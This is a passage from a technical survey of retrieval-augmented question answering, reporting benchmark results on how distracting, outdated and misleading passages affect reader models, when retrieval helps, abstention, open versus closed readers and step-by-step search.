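Irrelevant passages that ranked higher were more distracting. With a reranker, the irrelevant passages near the top were even more distracting. Reranking still raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 12 points in the tests by Chen and colleagues, because it also moved more of the right passages to the top. Irrelevant passages further down the list were less distracting, which may help explain why accuracy sometimes levels off at large k instead of collapsing.

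Fine-tuning can make a reader more resistant to distracting passages. When the retrieved passages did not contain the answer, Llama-3.1-8B got 12.8% of Natural Questions right. Fine-tuning on ordinary search results raised this to 21.0%, and fine-tuning on highly distracting passages raised it to 32.0%. When the answer was present, the model fine-tuned on highly distracting passages was slightly less accurate than the one fine-tuned on ordinary search results (59.8% versus 62.4%), but both beat the model without fine-tuning (56.7%).

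### Length or competition

Adding distractors also makes the input longer, which could lower accuracy on its own. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using single-hop questions and two small open models. In one condition, each model received an excerpt containing the answer, plus 19 distractors that BM25 had ranked highly. The second condition replaced 15 of these distractors with real passages from far down the ranking, which kept the number of passages the same and the length nearly the same. None of the distractors contained the answer.

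| Passages, 50 words each | Phi-2, exact match (%) | Phi-2, F1 (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 52.5 | 70.4 | 51.5 | 68.3 |
| Answer and 19 strong distractors | 24.5 | 45.9 | 22.0 | 38.7 |
| Answer, 4 strong and 15 weak distractors | 30.5 | 51.6 | 26.5 | 45.5 |

Weaker distractors recovered some of the lost accuracy, so competition between passages matters. But they recovered only 15–23% of it, and Qwen's improvement in exact match could be due to chance. The rest of the loss may come from having to read 20 passages instead of one, or from the four strong distractors that remained.

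The result also depends on how the researchers cut the passages. With 80-word excerpts, 19 strong distractors lowered Qwen's exact match only from 31.0% to 29.5%, and replacing them brought no improvement. In a similar test with 79 distractors, exact match was still 24.0%. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts make the right passage easier to recognise because they keep more of the context that supports the answer.

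### Distractors and reasoning models

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models that reason at length before answering. They ran existing benchmarks without distractors, with a random document, and with a distractor that a language model had written for the particular question. Scores for four of the models on two multi-hop sets are below, in percent.

| Model | MuSiQue, clean | MuSiQue, random | MuSiQue, written | MultiHop-RAG, clean | MultiHop-RAG, random | MultiHop-RAG, written |
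|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 75.8 | 66.0 | 29.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on both sets when it received a written distractor, while gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points on one and 5 on the other. A high score without distractors therefore did not guarantee robustness to them. Contrary to the usual pattern, a random document hurt DeepSeek-R1 far more than a written distractor did on MultiHop-RAG.

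The largest losses probably overstate the danger in ordinary RAG, because a model that is given the question and asked to write a distractor can produce something more misleading than a search would normally find. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion using real web pages that Wikipedia cites. Its 1,000 questions were written from Wikipedia articles of 2024 and 2025, with at most two hops each. Retrieval brought the accuracy of different leading models close together, and reasoning models were more reliable when the retrieved documents were wrong or conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Do and colleagues expect better retrievers to raise accuracy more cheaply than larger readers would.

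### Outdated passages

When facts change, passages that used to be correct become distractors that are especially hard to detect. To study these, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the 96,124 questions in *HOH* from monthly copies of Wikipedia made between June and November 2024. They constructed each question as follows.

1. A program compares two copies of the same article and finds the sentences that changed.
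2. Simple rules discard edits such as spelling corrections.
3. A small language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs that people had labeled, decides whether the remaining edits change a fact. It is right 96.8% of the time.
4. A larger model writes a question that the two sentences answer differently, and records both answers.
5. Further checks by language models remove unclear questions and wrong answers.

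One question is which NBA team Russell Westbrook plays for. The answer is the Los Angeles Clippers in the July copy and the Denver Nuggets in the August copy. If the fact changes again, the program adds the new answer and marks the previous one as outdated.

The old and new sentences about Westbrook match the question almost equally well. The team's name is not in the question, so changing Clippers to Nuggets barely affects the BM25 score. An embedding retriever has much the same problem, since both sentences are about which team Westbrook plays for. An outdated passage answers the question completely, whereas an ordinary distractor usually lacks something the question asks for.

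Ouyang and colleagues used BM25 to search both current and old versions of the articles. The top five results included a document with the current answer for 87.1% of the questions and one with an outdated answer for 88.4%. Lowering the scores of older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated answer in the results to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with the current answer to 70.2%. Favoring new pages is a crude remedy because an old page can still be correct.

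The researchers then tested three open readers on 10,000 questions with a fixed set of passages. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the latest information. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of correct answers and the second is the percentage of wrong or misleading ones. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
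|---|---|---|---|
| Current and 1 distractor | 93.2 / 4.1 | 90.3 / 4.6 | 79.8 / 3.5 |
| Current and 6 distractors | 92.6 / 4.6 | 86.9 / 6.0 | 74.9 / 4.6 |
| Current and outdated, most relevant first | 83.0 / 10.1 | 68.1 / 17.2 | 55.6 / 21.7 |
| Current and outdated, newest first | 90.1 / 6.2 | 71.3 / 15.8 | 42.1 / 34.3 |
| Current and outdated, newest last | 75.1 / 14.0 | 63.7 / 19.2 | 70.0 / 8.5 |

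The first and third rows both have two passages. Replacing the ordinary distractor with an outdated passage lowered accuracy by 10 points for the largest model and by 22 and 24 points for the two smaller ones. For all three models, one outdated passage lowered accuracy more than six ordinary distractors did.

No passage order was best for every model. Llama 70B did best with the newest passage first, but Qwen answered correctly 70% of the time with the newest passage last and 42% with it first. Qwen may give more weight to the last passage, whatever its date.

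Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which passages were current. Llama 70B answered 93.2% of questions correctly when it identified both the current and the outdated passage, but only 24.7% when it misjudged both. Easy questions may account for some of this difference.

An outdated passage can be worse than no relevant passage. When a search returned only outdated passages, the models often gave the old answer confidently, but they were more likely to say they did not know when it returned neither the old nor the new answer.

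Each of these questions comes from a single article, so they do not test what happens when one link in a multi-hop chain is out of date. The old passages are also near-copies of the new ones, while outdated pages on the web vary more and may be easier or harder to recognise. A company that controls its own collection can avoid part of the problem by deleting the old version when it adds the new one, which a web search system can't do.

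### Misleading documents and the case for no retrieval

In the gain formula, retrieval lowers accuracy when sufficient passages are rare and the others do harm. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, created such a case from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models judged each claim true or false, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The retrieval collection was 16,331 Reddit posts.

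GPT-4 judged each claim using one post at a time. A post counted as supporting if it led GPT-4 to the right verdict and misleading if it led to the wrong one. Of the posts, 16% were supporting, 11% misleading and the rest unrelated. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the eight models.

| Reader | No documents | Top 1 | Top 5 | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
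| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |

All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it, even though the prompts included a warning that the documents might be unrelated or wrong. o4-mini's loss is small enough to be due to chance. Retrieving five posts instead of one raised the share of claims with at least one misleading post from 21% to 45%. DeepSeek-R1 dropped another 9 points with five posts, but GPT-4o, o4-mini and Llama improved slightly, perhaps because the extra posts also included supporting ones.

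The scores in the last column are low partly by design, because it includes only posts that had already misled GPT-4. The top 1 and top 5 columns are a fairer test, but only of a collection without reliable sources. A search that included PolitiFact's own articles would probably have raised accuracy. The experiment does show that a reader can lose accuracy when it is given passages from a poor collection, even if it has been warned.

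### Predicting when retrieval helps

If retrieval helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to use it only where it helps. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) proposed an early rule for this in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They tested models on questions about people, places and works of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, about which the models had stored little information. It could hurt with well-known subjects, where the model could often answer correctly without it and a bad passage could lead to a wrong answer. A system that retrieved passages only for the less popular subjects did better than one that always retrieved them.

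Tang and colleagues found that page views are a poor guide to whether a model can supply a recent fact, because a model can answer many questions about a famous person and still be unable to name that person's new job.

Dado and colleagues defined the benefit that they tried to predict for each question as

$$\text{gain}=\log\frac{Q_{\text{RAG}}+\epsilon}{Q_{\text{alone}}+\epsilon}$$

where the two Qs are the quality of the answers with and without passages, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Besides Falcon3-10B with BM25, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and an embedding retriever, E5. The table groups the main predictors by the information they use. A correlation of 1 would mean that predicted and actual gains rise and fall in perfect proportion.

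| Information used | Correlation with actual gain |
|---|---|
| Question and word statistics | about 0 to 0.1 |
| Retrieval scores of the passages | about 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Question and text of the passages | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The reader's internal state before it answers | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and both answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The most accurate predictor needs both answers, so it saves no work. Internal Prober, which uses the reader's internal state, takes less computation because it stops before the reader generates any text. It runs the question through the reader once alone and once with the top five passages, and small trained components then estimate how good each answer would be. The system still has to search before it can decide whether to use the results.

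Dado and colleagues used this predictor to choose between Falcon's two answers and had GPT-4o grade the results. The table gives the average grades, on a scale of 0 to 100, with BM25 as the retriever.

| Strategy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use passages | 38.0 | 31.7 | 62.3 |
| Always use passages | 47.7 | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| Internal Prober chooses | 50.1 | 53.0 | 78.2 |
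| Perfect choice | 55.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 |

Choosing added about 2 points on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two mostly single-hop sets. On HotpotQA, the multi-hop set, the half-point improvement was not statistically significant. Even a perfect choice would have added only 6 to 8 points, because retrieval already helped on average.

A better retriever could improve answers more than selection does. Falcon's average quality on Natural Questions, measured by whether the reference answer implies the model's answer, was 0.387 when it always used BM25 passages. The best selection method raised this to 0.414, while always using E5 passages instead raised it to 0.536. Selection also generally closed less of the gap to a perfect choice with E5 than with BM25, probably because E5 returned fewer bad passages to avoid.

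The predictions also depend on how answer quality is measured. For Llama on Natural Questions, BM25 passages raised average quality from 0.306 to 0.345 on a measure of similarity in meaning, but lowered it from 0.439 to 0.329 on the measure based on implication. Predictors trained on different measures could therefore make opposite predictions about whether retrieval would help with the same question.

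Internal Prober needs access to the model's internals, so outside users of closed models cannot use it. Dado and colleagues trained it on 24,000 questions from each dataset and tested it on questions from the same dataset, using models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. Their passages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the study does not show whether such a predictor could recognise a question about a recent fact or tell a current passage from an outdated one.

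## Experiments that give weaker and stronger models the same passages

When two models receive identical passages, any difference between their answers comes from the models. Researchers have often used such tests to compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. In tests from 2024, the best closed models used the passages much better than open models did. By 2026, the strongest open models used passages about as well as many closed ones, though open models still varied widely.

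### News questions with retrieved and gold passages

Tang and Yang (2024), in *MultiHop-RAG*, collected 609 English-language news articles from September to December 2023, a period too recent for the training data of several models then in wide use. GPT-4 wrote most of the 2,556 questions by combining two to four facts about the same person, company or topic. There are four types:

- Inference questions (816) describe something in several ways and ask for its name.
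- Comparison questions (856) ask whether reports agree or differ, usually with a yes or no answer.
- Temporal questions (583) ask about the order or consistency of reports over time, with answers such as "before" or "yes".
- Null questions (301) concern things that the articles never mention, so the right reply is that there is not enough information.

One comparison question asks whether a *Fortune* article links the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises to past conditions while a *Sydney Morning Herald* article links its future decisions to incoming data. The question names both sources and describes both claims, so there is no bridge entity to find.

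Each reader received the top six passages, of up to 256 tokens each, from the best retriever that Tang and Yang tested. This retriever, an embedding model with a reranker, found 66% of the gold evidence in its top four passages and 75% in its top ten. In a second run, the readers received the gold evidence instead. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reader | Kind | Retrieved passages | Gold evidence | Difference (points) |
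|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | 56 | 89 | 33 |
| Claude 2.1 | closed | 52 | 56 | 4 |
| PaLM | closed | 47 | 74 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | closed | 44 | 57 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | open | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | open | 28 | 32 | 4 |

Retrieval was the main limit for GPT-4, which answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly when given the right evidence. Llama 2 and Mixtral still got about two in three wrong with that evidence. Their main limit was how well they read the passages, so even a perfect retriever would have helped them little. Although Claude 2.1 is a closed model and nearly matched GPT-4 on the retrieved passages, it also gained little from the right evidence, only 4 points.

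The gold-evidence run leaves out the null questions, which have no evidence. GPT-4 and Mixtral both handled these questions fairly well, which raised their scores in the first run. If each model had answered every null question correctly, its accuracy on the other questions in that run would have been 50% for GPT-4, 23% for Mixtral and 18% for Llama 2. Gold evidence would then have added 39 points for GPT-4 and 13 or 14 for the two open models. GPT-4 would still have gained more than the open models, but the contrast would be less stark than in the table.

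The open models' scores with gold evidence are surprisingly low. Comparison and temporal questions make up 64% of the second run, so a model that guessed right on half of these and got every inference question wrong would score about 32%, the same as Llama 2. Tang and Yang found that Mixtral misread negations and mixed up the order of events. Some answers may also have lost credit for their wording, since the reference answers are single words or names.

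### Labeling passages as sufficient

A deployed reader model gets a mixture of good and bad passages, not just the gold evidence. Joren and colleagues therefore left the passages unchanged and sorted the questions by whether the context was sufficient to answer them.

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label thousands of cases. The prompt contained one worked example and told the model to list the questions it would need to settle, answer them in turn and then give a verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. A simpler method, checking whether the passages contained the reference answer, was right 81% of the time and requires that answer, which a deployed system does not have.

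The study used three sets of questions and kept at most 6,000 tokens of context for each question.

| Test set | Questions | Source of the passages | Sufficient context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 452 | web pages chosen by the dataset's makers | 77 |
| HotpotQA | 500 | top 5 from an embedding search of Wikipedia | about 44 |
| MuSiQue | 500 | the 20 passages supplied with each question | 45 |

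### Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions

The main models tested were the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open Gemma 2 27B. A language model compared each reply with the reference answer and marked it correct, wrong or an abstention.

Joren and colleagues found that leading models gave correct answers 20 to 40 percentage points more often when the context was sufficient. When the context was insufficient, the closed models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Claude abstained more often than Gemini or GPT-4o in these cases and gave fewer correct answers.

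Passages made the models less likely to abstain overall. Claude abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without passages and to 66.1% of those with insufficient context. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context, and these may be harder, so the passages may not account for the whole increase.

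The first version of the study also reports results for two smaller open models. Their prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they were uncertain. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

| Reader | Passages | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 2.8 / 76.4 / 20.8 | 18.8 / 57.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | retrieved | 19.6 / 53.6 / 26.8 | 36.8 / 40.4 / 22.8 |
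| Mistral 7B | none | 6.6 / 29.8 / 63.6 | 32.0 / 7.6 / 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B | retrieved | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |

These models failed on many questions that the passages could answer. On MuSiQue, Llama correctly answered at most 44% of the questions with sufficient context, and Mistral at most 65%. These limits assume that all of each model's correct answers came from those questions. The real shares are probably lower, since some correct answers must have come from memory or guessing.

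When they failed, however, Llama mostly abstained, while Mistral mostly gave wrong answers. This difference likely reflects how their developers trained them to respond when unsure. Size and openness don't explain it, because both are small open models.

Some errors on sufficient context arose because the reference answer conflicted with the passages, so a reader that followed the text was marked wrong. In other cases the reader had every fact but combined them wrongly, for instance on questions that needed several hops or some arithmetic. Joren and colleagues could not identify the cause of many of the remaining errors.

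### When insufficient passages still help

A model can still answer correctly from insufficient context when the passages supply part of the answer. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages describe the title as a video game and say that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but they never state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. A reader can easily infer this, but the labeling rules do not allow the inference. Passages can also clarify an ambiguous question, which the model can then answer from memory.

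A system that always abstained on insufficient context would give none of these correct answers. Models with more knowledge probably benefit most from partial evidence, because they can fill more gaps.

### Choosing when to answer

Joren and colleagues built a selective-answering method that avoids an all-or-nothing rule. It estimates the probability that an answer is wrong from two signals:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1c+\beta_2u)}}$$

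Here c is the reader's estimate of its chance of being right, and u is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise. The weights β come from fitting the formula to earlier answers. The system gives the reader's answer only if the estimated probability of error is below a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and usually raises accuracy on the ones it answers.

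To get c from Gemma, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge each one five times. This would have cost too much with the closed models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. A smaller model, FLAMe, supplied u. Because FLAMe has a small context window, the researchers split the passages into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the context as sufficient if FLAMe judged any single piece sufficient. This method is poorly suited to multi-hop questions, because two needed facts can fall into different pieces.

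Adding the sufficiency label raised the percentage of given answers that were correct by 2–10 points for Gemini, GPT-4o and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. When Gemini answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions, the gain was over 5 points, which means at least three or four wrong answers replaced by correct ones for every 100 questions asked. The label made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue because its fitted weight was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and its confidence alone predicted most of the errors that the method could predict.

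Training the reader to abstain worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, using "I don't know" as the target answer for 400 that had insufficient context. Llama then abstained on 38.8% of questions, down from 53.6%. Its correct answers rose from 19.6% to 25.0%, but its wrong answers rose more, from 26.8% to 36.2%. This may be because the target was still an actual answer in four out of five training examples.

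### Missing, conflicting and false evidence

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) altered passages in three ways and tested 18 models on them. They instructed the models to use only the passages, even where these contradicted common knowledge.

For about 2,400 questions, a language model removed the evidence for the answer but left related details in place, and the right reply was "unknown". For another 1,500, it added a second document supporting a different answer, and the right reply was "conflict". In one, the first document gives the tiger in *Life of Pi* its real name, Richard Parker, and the second calls it William Shakespeare. The last 1,000 were school science questions with invented evidence for a false answer, such as that a branch floats because wood is magnetic, and the model being tested got credit for choosing the false answer.

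The table gives accuracy on the first two tasks in percent, counting any of several phrases that express the right reply.

| Reader | Kind | Missing evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 63.0 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 59.9 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | closed | 48.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | open | 54.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | open | 50.7 | 27.1 |
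| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 49.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 38.8 | 37.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | open | 25.3 | 4.0 |

Three closed models detected conflicts far better than any open model. They had no such lead when evidence was missing, where Gemma 2 9B did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models did better in some families but not in others. Llama 3.1 70B beat the 8B version by 10 points on missing evidence and 19 on conflicts, but Gemma 2 27B was only 4 points better than the 9B version on missing evidence and 2 points worse on conflicts.

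How well a model answers questions is a poor guide to how well it abstains when the evidence is missing. With the original passages, Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly, close to the best model's 80.1%. When the evidence was missing, it replied with the exact word "unknown" to only 7.4%. Phi-3-medium would therefore look almost as good as the leading models on a benchmark where every question has an answer.

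GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without passages. With the invented evidence, it gave the answer that the passages supported only 47.5% of the time, although people found that answer 95% of the time on a sample. A low score here means that the model did not follow the instruction to use only the passages, not that it was misinformed, since its answer from memory was usually correct.

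Whether a reader model should rely on a retrieved passage that contradicts its memory depends on why the two differ. The passage is right if a minister has changed since training, but memory may be right if the passage is a false rumor, as with many of the Reddit posts that misled models in tests by Zeng and colleagues. No fixed level of reliance suits both cases, so the model also needs clues such as the passage's date and source.

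Telling models to look for conflicts also lowered their accuracy when the evidence was sound, from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Asking models to reason step by step improved accuracy on both missing and conflicting evidence, but the best score on missing evidence was only 71.8%.

### What "open" and "closed" stood for

Whether a model's weights are public has no direct effect on how it reads a passage, but in these early tests the open models also differed from the closed ones in other ways. Joren and colleagues compared leading closed models with open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. The first version of their paper contrasts proprietary with open-source models, while the later version contrasts larger models that have higher baseline performance with smaller, weaker ones. The results don't favor either description because the sample included no large open model.

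The models differed in more than size. The Llama 2 model in MultiHop-RAG and the Llama 3.1 model in *FaithEval* both have 70 billion parameters, but the newer one had much better training. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, did worse than several small open models released later. To isolate size, researchers can compare models from the same family and generation, such as the two Llama 3.1 models. *LiveSearchBench* also allows this comparison. Its gain from retrieval on 2025 facts rose from 13 points with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 20 with the 14-billion-parameter version.

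The choice of models can also create or hide a difference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often ten models invented references without passages to work from. The average was 41.3% for five open models and 42.3% for five closed ones. The closed group contained both the best model, GPT-5-mini at 11.4%, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 56.8%. A study that included only one of these two would have reached a different conclusion about closed models.

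### The same news questions in 2026

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reused the MultiHop-RAG questions to test newer models, including strong open ones. It left out the null questions and used one embedding retriever without a reranker. In another condition, each reader received the full text of every article that contained gold evidence, mixed with 20 other articles. The input averaged about 241,000 characters, so the reader still had to find the facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

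| Reader | Kind | Questions | Top 10 passages | Top 200 passages | Gold articles and 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 50 | 60.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 50 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 50 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 200 | 53.0 | 72.5 | 88.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 200 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | open | 200 | 43.5 | 51.0 | 75.5 |

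The gap between open and closed readers has disappeared. GLM-5.2 had the highest score with the gold articles, and all three open models scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the top ten passages. Because the closed models answered only 50 questions, their scores have a margin of error of 11 to 14 points, and the ranking among the better models is uncertain. The change since 2024 is too large to be due to chance. Llama 2 and Mixtral scored 32% and 36% with short gold passages, whereas the three open models now score 75–88% with much longer text.

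Retrieval now limits the strong open models as well. Supplying the gold articles instead of the top ten passages raised accuracy by 22 to 36 points for the closed models and by 28 to 35 for the open ones. The top ten passages included at least one piece of gold evidence for 82% of the 2,255 answerable questions, but they included every piece for only 19% of those questions and only 8% of the inference questions.

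These scores still reflect more than reading. Of the 50 questions given to the closed models, 28% had all their gold evidence in the top ten passages, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. It therefore got at least 32% of the questions right with incomplete evidence. Guessing would help with the many yes-or-no answers, and models from 2025 and 2026 may have been trained on news from 2023. Without closed-book scores, it is hard to tell how much that training contributed.

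Differences between readers became clearer with more passages. Going from 10 to 200 passages raised the share of the 50 questions with complete evidence from 28% to 90%. GPT-5 gained 18 points, and GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B gained about 20 each on their larger sample. Nemotron, the smallest open model, gained only 7.5. It did well with complete articles, so it may have trouble piecing together many separate fragments. Better ranking would probably help such a reader more than a longer list of passages.

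The effect of requiring citations also varied by reader. When the readers had to list the lines that supported each answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy with the gold articles rose from 68% to 82%, GLM-5.2's barely changed, GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 75% to 54%, and Nemotron's fell from 75.5% to 48.2%. A weaker reader may be able to answer a question but fail to give the answer in the required form, which matters when an assistant has to show its sources.

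### Abstention and contradiction in newer models

The same study tested five newer closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions about research papers, each identified only by an author's name or a few words of its title. The prompt told the models to reply "NA" if the text did not contain the answer. On answerable questions, the models declined to answer 24–40% of the time when given retrieved paragraphs and 13–18% of the time when given all eleven candidate papers in full.

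Many of the extra abstentions were probably justified, because the retriever had often missed the needed paragraph. The increase suggests that these models abstain more readily than the 2024 models, although the sample had only 38 answerable questions and the prompt differed.

Another test hid two related facts in texts of up to a million characters. One question asks which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. One sentence in the text says that a character is vegan, and another gives the second fact needed for the answer. When *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* made the second sentence contradict common knowledge, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained highly accurate, but the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell sharply. As with the news questions, both open and closed models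 had strong and weak results.

### Harder reading and the decision to search

Other tests from 2026 include open models from the Qwen and Kimi families, but none measures question answering from identical retrieved passages. The closest is *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which had models judge whether and how scientific papers misrepresent the work they cite. With every citation weighted equally, the best open model, Qwen 3.5, scored 79.5 and the best closed model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 80.0. With each type of error weighted equally, Qwen 3.5 scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol, the best closed model by that measure.

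Seven models in that study could run with or without extended reasoning. Turning it on raised the first score by 6.5 points on average, while the best open and closed models differed by only half a point. Comparing an open model without extended reasoning to a closed one with it could therefore show a large gap unrelated to openness.

The best closed model can still have a clear lead on harder reading. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), models had to find the errors in mathematics papers they were given. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%, against 51.5% for the best open model, GLM-5.3, and 48.8% for Kimi K3. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both closed, found about 54%, so the large gap is between GPT-6 Astra and all the other models. Checking a proof takes far more mathematical skill than combining two facts from the news, so such a lead may not carry over to ordinary RAG.

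When models run their own searches, they no longer receive the same passages, and whether they search can matter more than how well they read. In *BlindToChange*, three open models were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the models used little reasoning effort. *BlindToChange* attributes much of the difference to questions about people who had recently died. GPT-5.4 did not search on 58.5% of these questions and Gemini did not on 56.5%, compared with at most 30% for the open models. When Gemini did search, it was right 80.5% of the time, about as often as the open models.

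With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5% of the questions about deaths and became the most accurate model on them. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 52.5 points to 18.5. A test that supplied the passages would not have revealed the original problem, because the model would not have had to decide whether to search.

### Larger gains and higher scores

A model can gain more from retrieval than another and still be less accurate. On HotpotQA, passages raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 18 points and Mistral 7B's by 15, but Mistral finished 10 points ahead because it answered more questions correctly without them. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-OSS-120B gained almost as much from search as GPT-5 (40 points against 44) but finished 27 points behind.

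Accuracy also treats a wrong answer the same as an abstention, though a wrong answer can do more harm. Mistral was wrong on 44.2% of the HotpotQA questions and Llama on 22.8%. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention counts as zero, Llama scores 14 points per 100 questions and Mistral scores 2. Someone who can easily check the answers might still prefer Mistral, but someone who will act on them unchecked might prefer Llama.

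Whether to pay for a better retriever or a better reader also depends on the difference between the reader's accuracy with sufficient context (a_1 in the gain formula) and with insufficient context (a_0). If a better retriever raises the share of questions with sufficient context by Δs, and a_1 and a_0 stay the same, accuracy rises by Δs(a_1 − a_0). Joren and colleagues put the difference at 20 to 40 points for the leading models of 2024, so raising the share by 10 points would add 2 to 4 points of accuracy. A better reader that raised a_1 by 10 points would add 4.5 points when 45% of questions have sufficient context, as on MuSiQue, and 7.7 points when 77% do, as on FreshQA.

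## Comparisons of searching once with searching step by step

A system can often answer more multi-hop questions by searching more than once, even with the same retriever and reader. Most comparisons of one-pass retrieval with step-by-step search find a gain, but the step-by-step system usually also reads more passages and reasons for longer, and only some studies control for either difference.

### The search loop

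*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi et al., 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Searching with this question finds the Wikipedia article on Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, but the article does not give the country. The missing bridge entity is Mack Rides, which built the ride.

A step-by-step search would go roughly as follows.

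1. The model breaks the question down into "Who manufactured Lost Gravity?" and "In what country is that company?"
2. It searches for the first part.
3. It reads the passages and finds the bridge entity, Mack Rides.
4. It carries the name forward into the next query, "In what country is Mack Rides?"
5. It decides whether the passages now answer the whole question. If they do, or if it has used up its searches, it answers. Otherwise it searches again.

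### Prompting a model to search

Self-Ask, a method from 2022, prompts a language model to write sub-questions and looks up each one with Google. In IRCoT, the method of Trivedi and colleagues, the model writes reasoning one sentence at a time instead of sub-questions. The system uses each sentence as the next search query, and the model uses the retrieved paragraphs to write another sentence. The loop ends when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps, and the model then answers from all the collected paragraphs. IRCoT needs no training, only some worked examples in the prompt.

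Trivedi and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search, using BM25 for both. Each method could collect at most 15 paragraphs, so collecting more paragraphs can't explain the difference. The table gives IRCoT's gain over a single search, in points. IIRC is a fourth test set, in which each question starts from a given passage.

| Test set | GPT-3, recall | GPT-3, token F1 | Flan-T5-XXL, recall | Flan-T5-XXL, token F1 |
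|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.6 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
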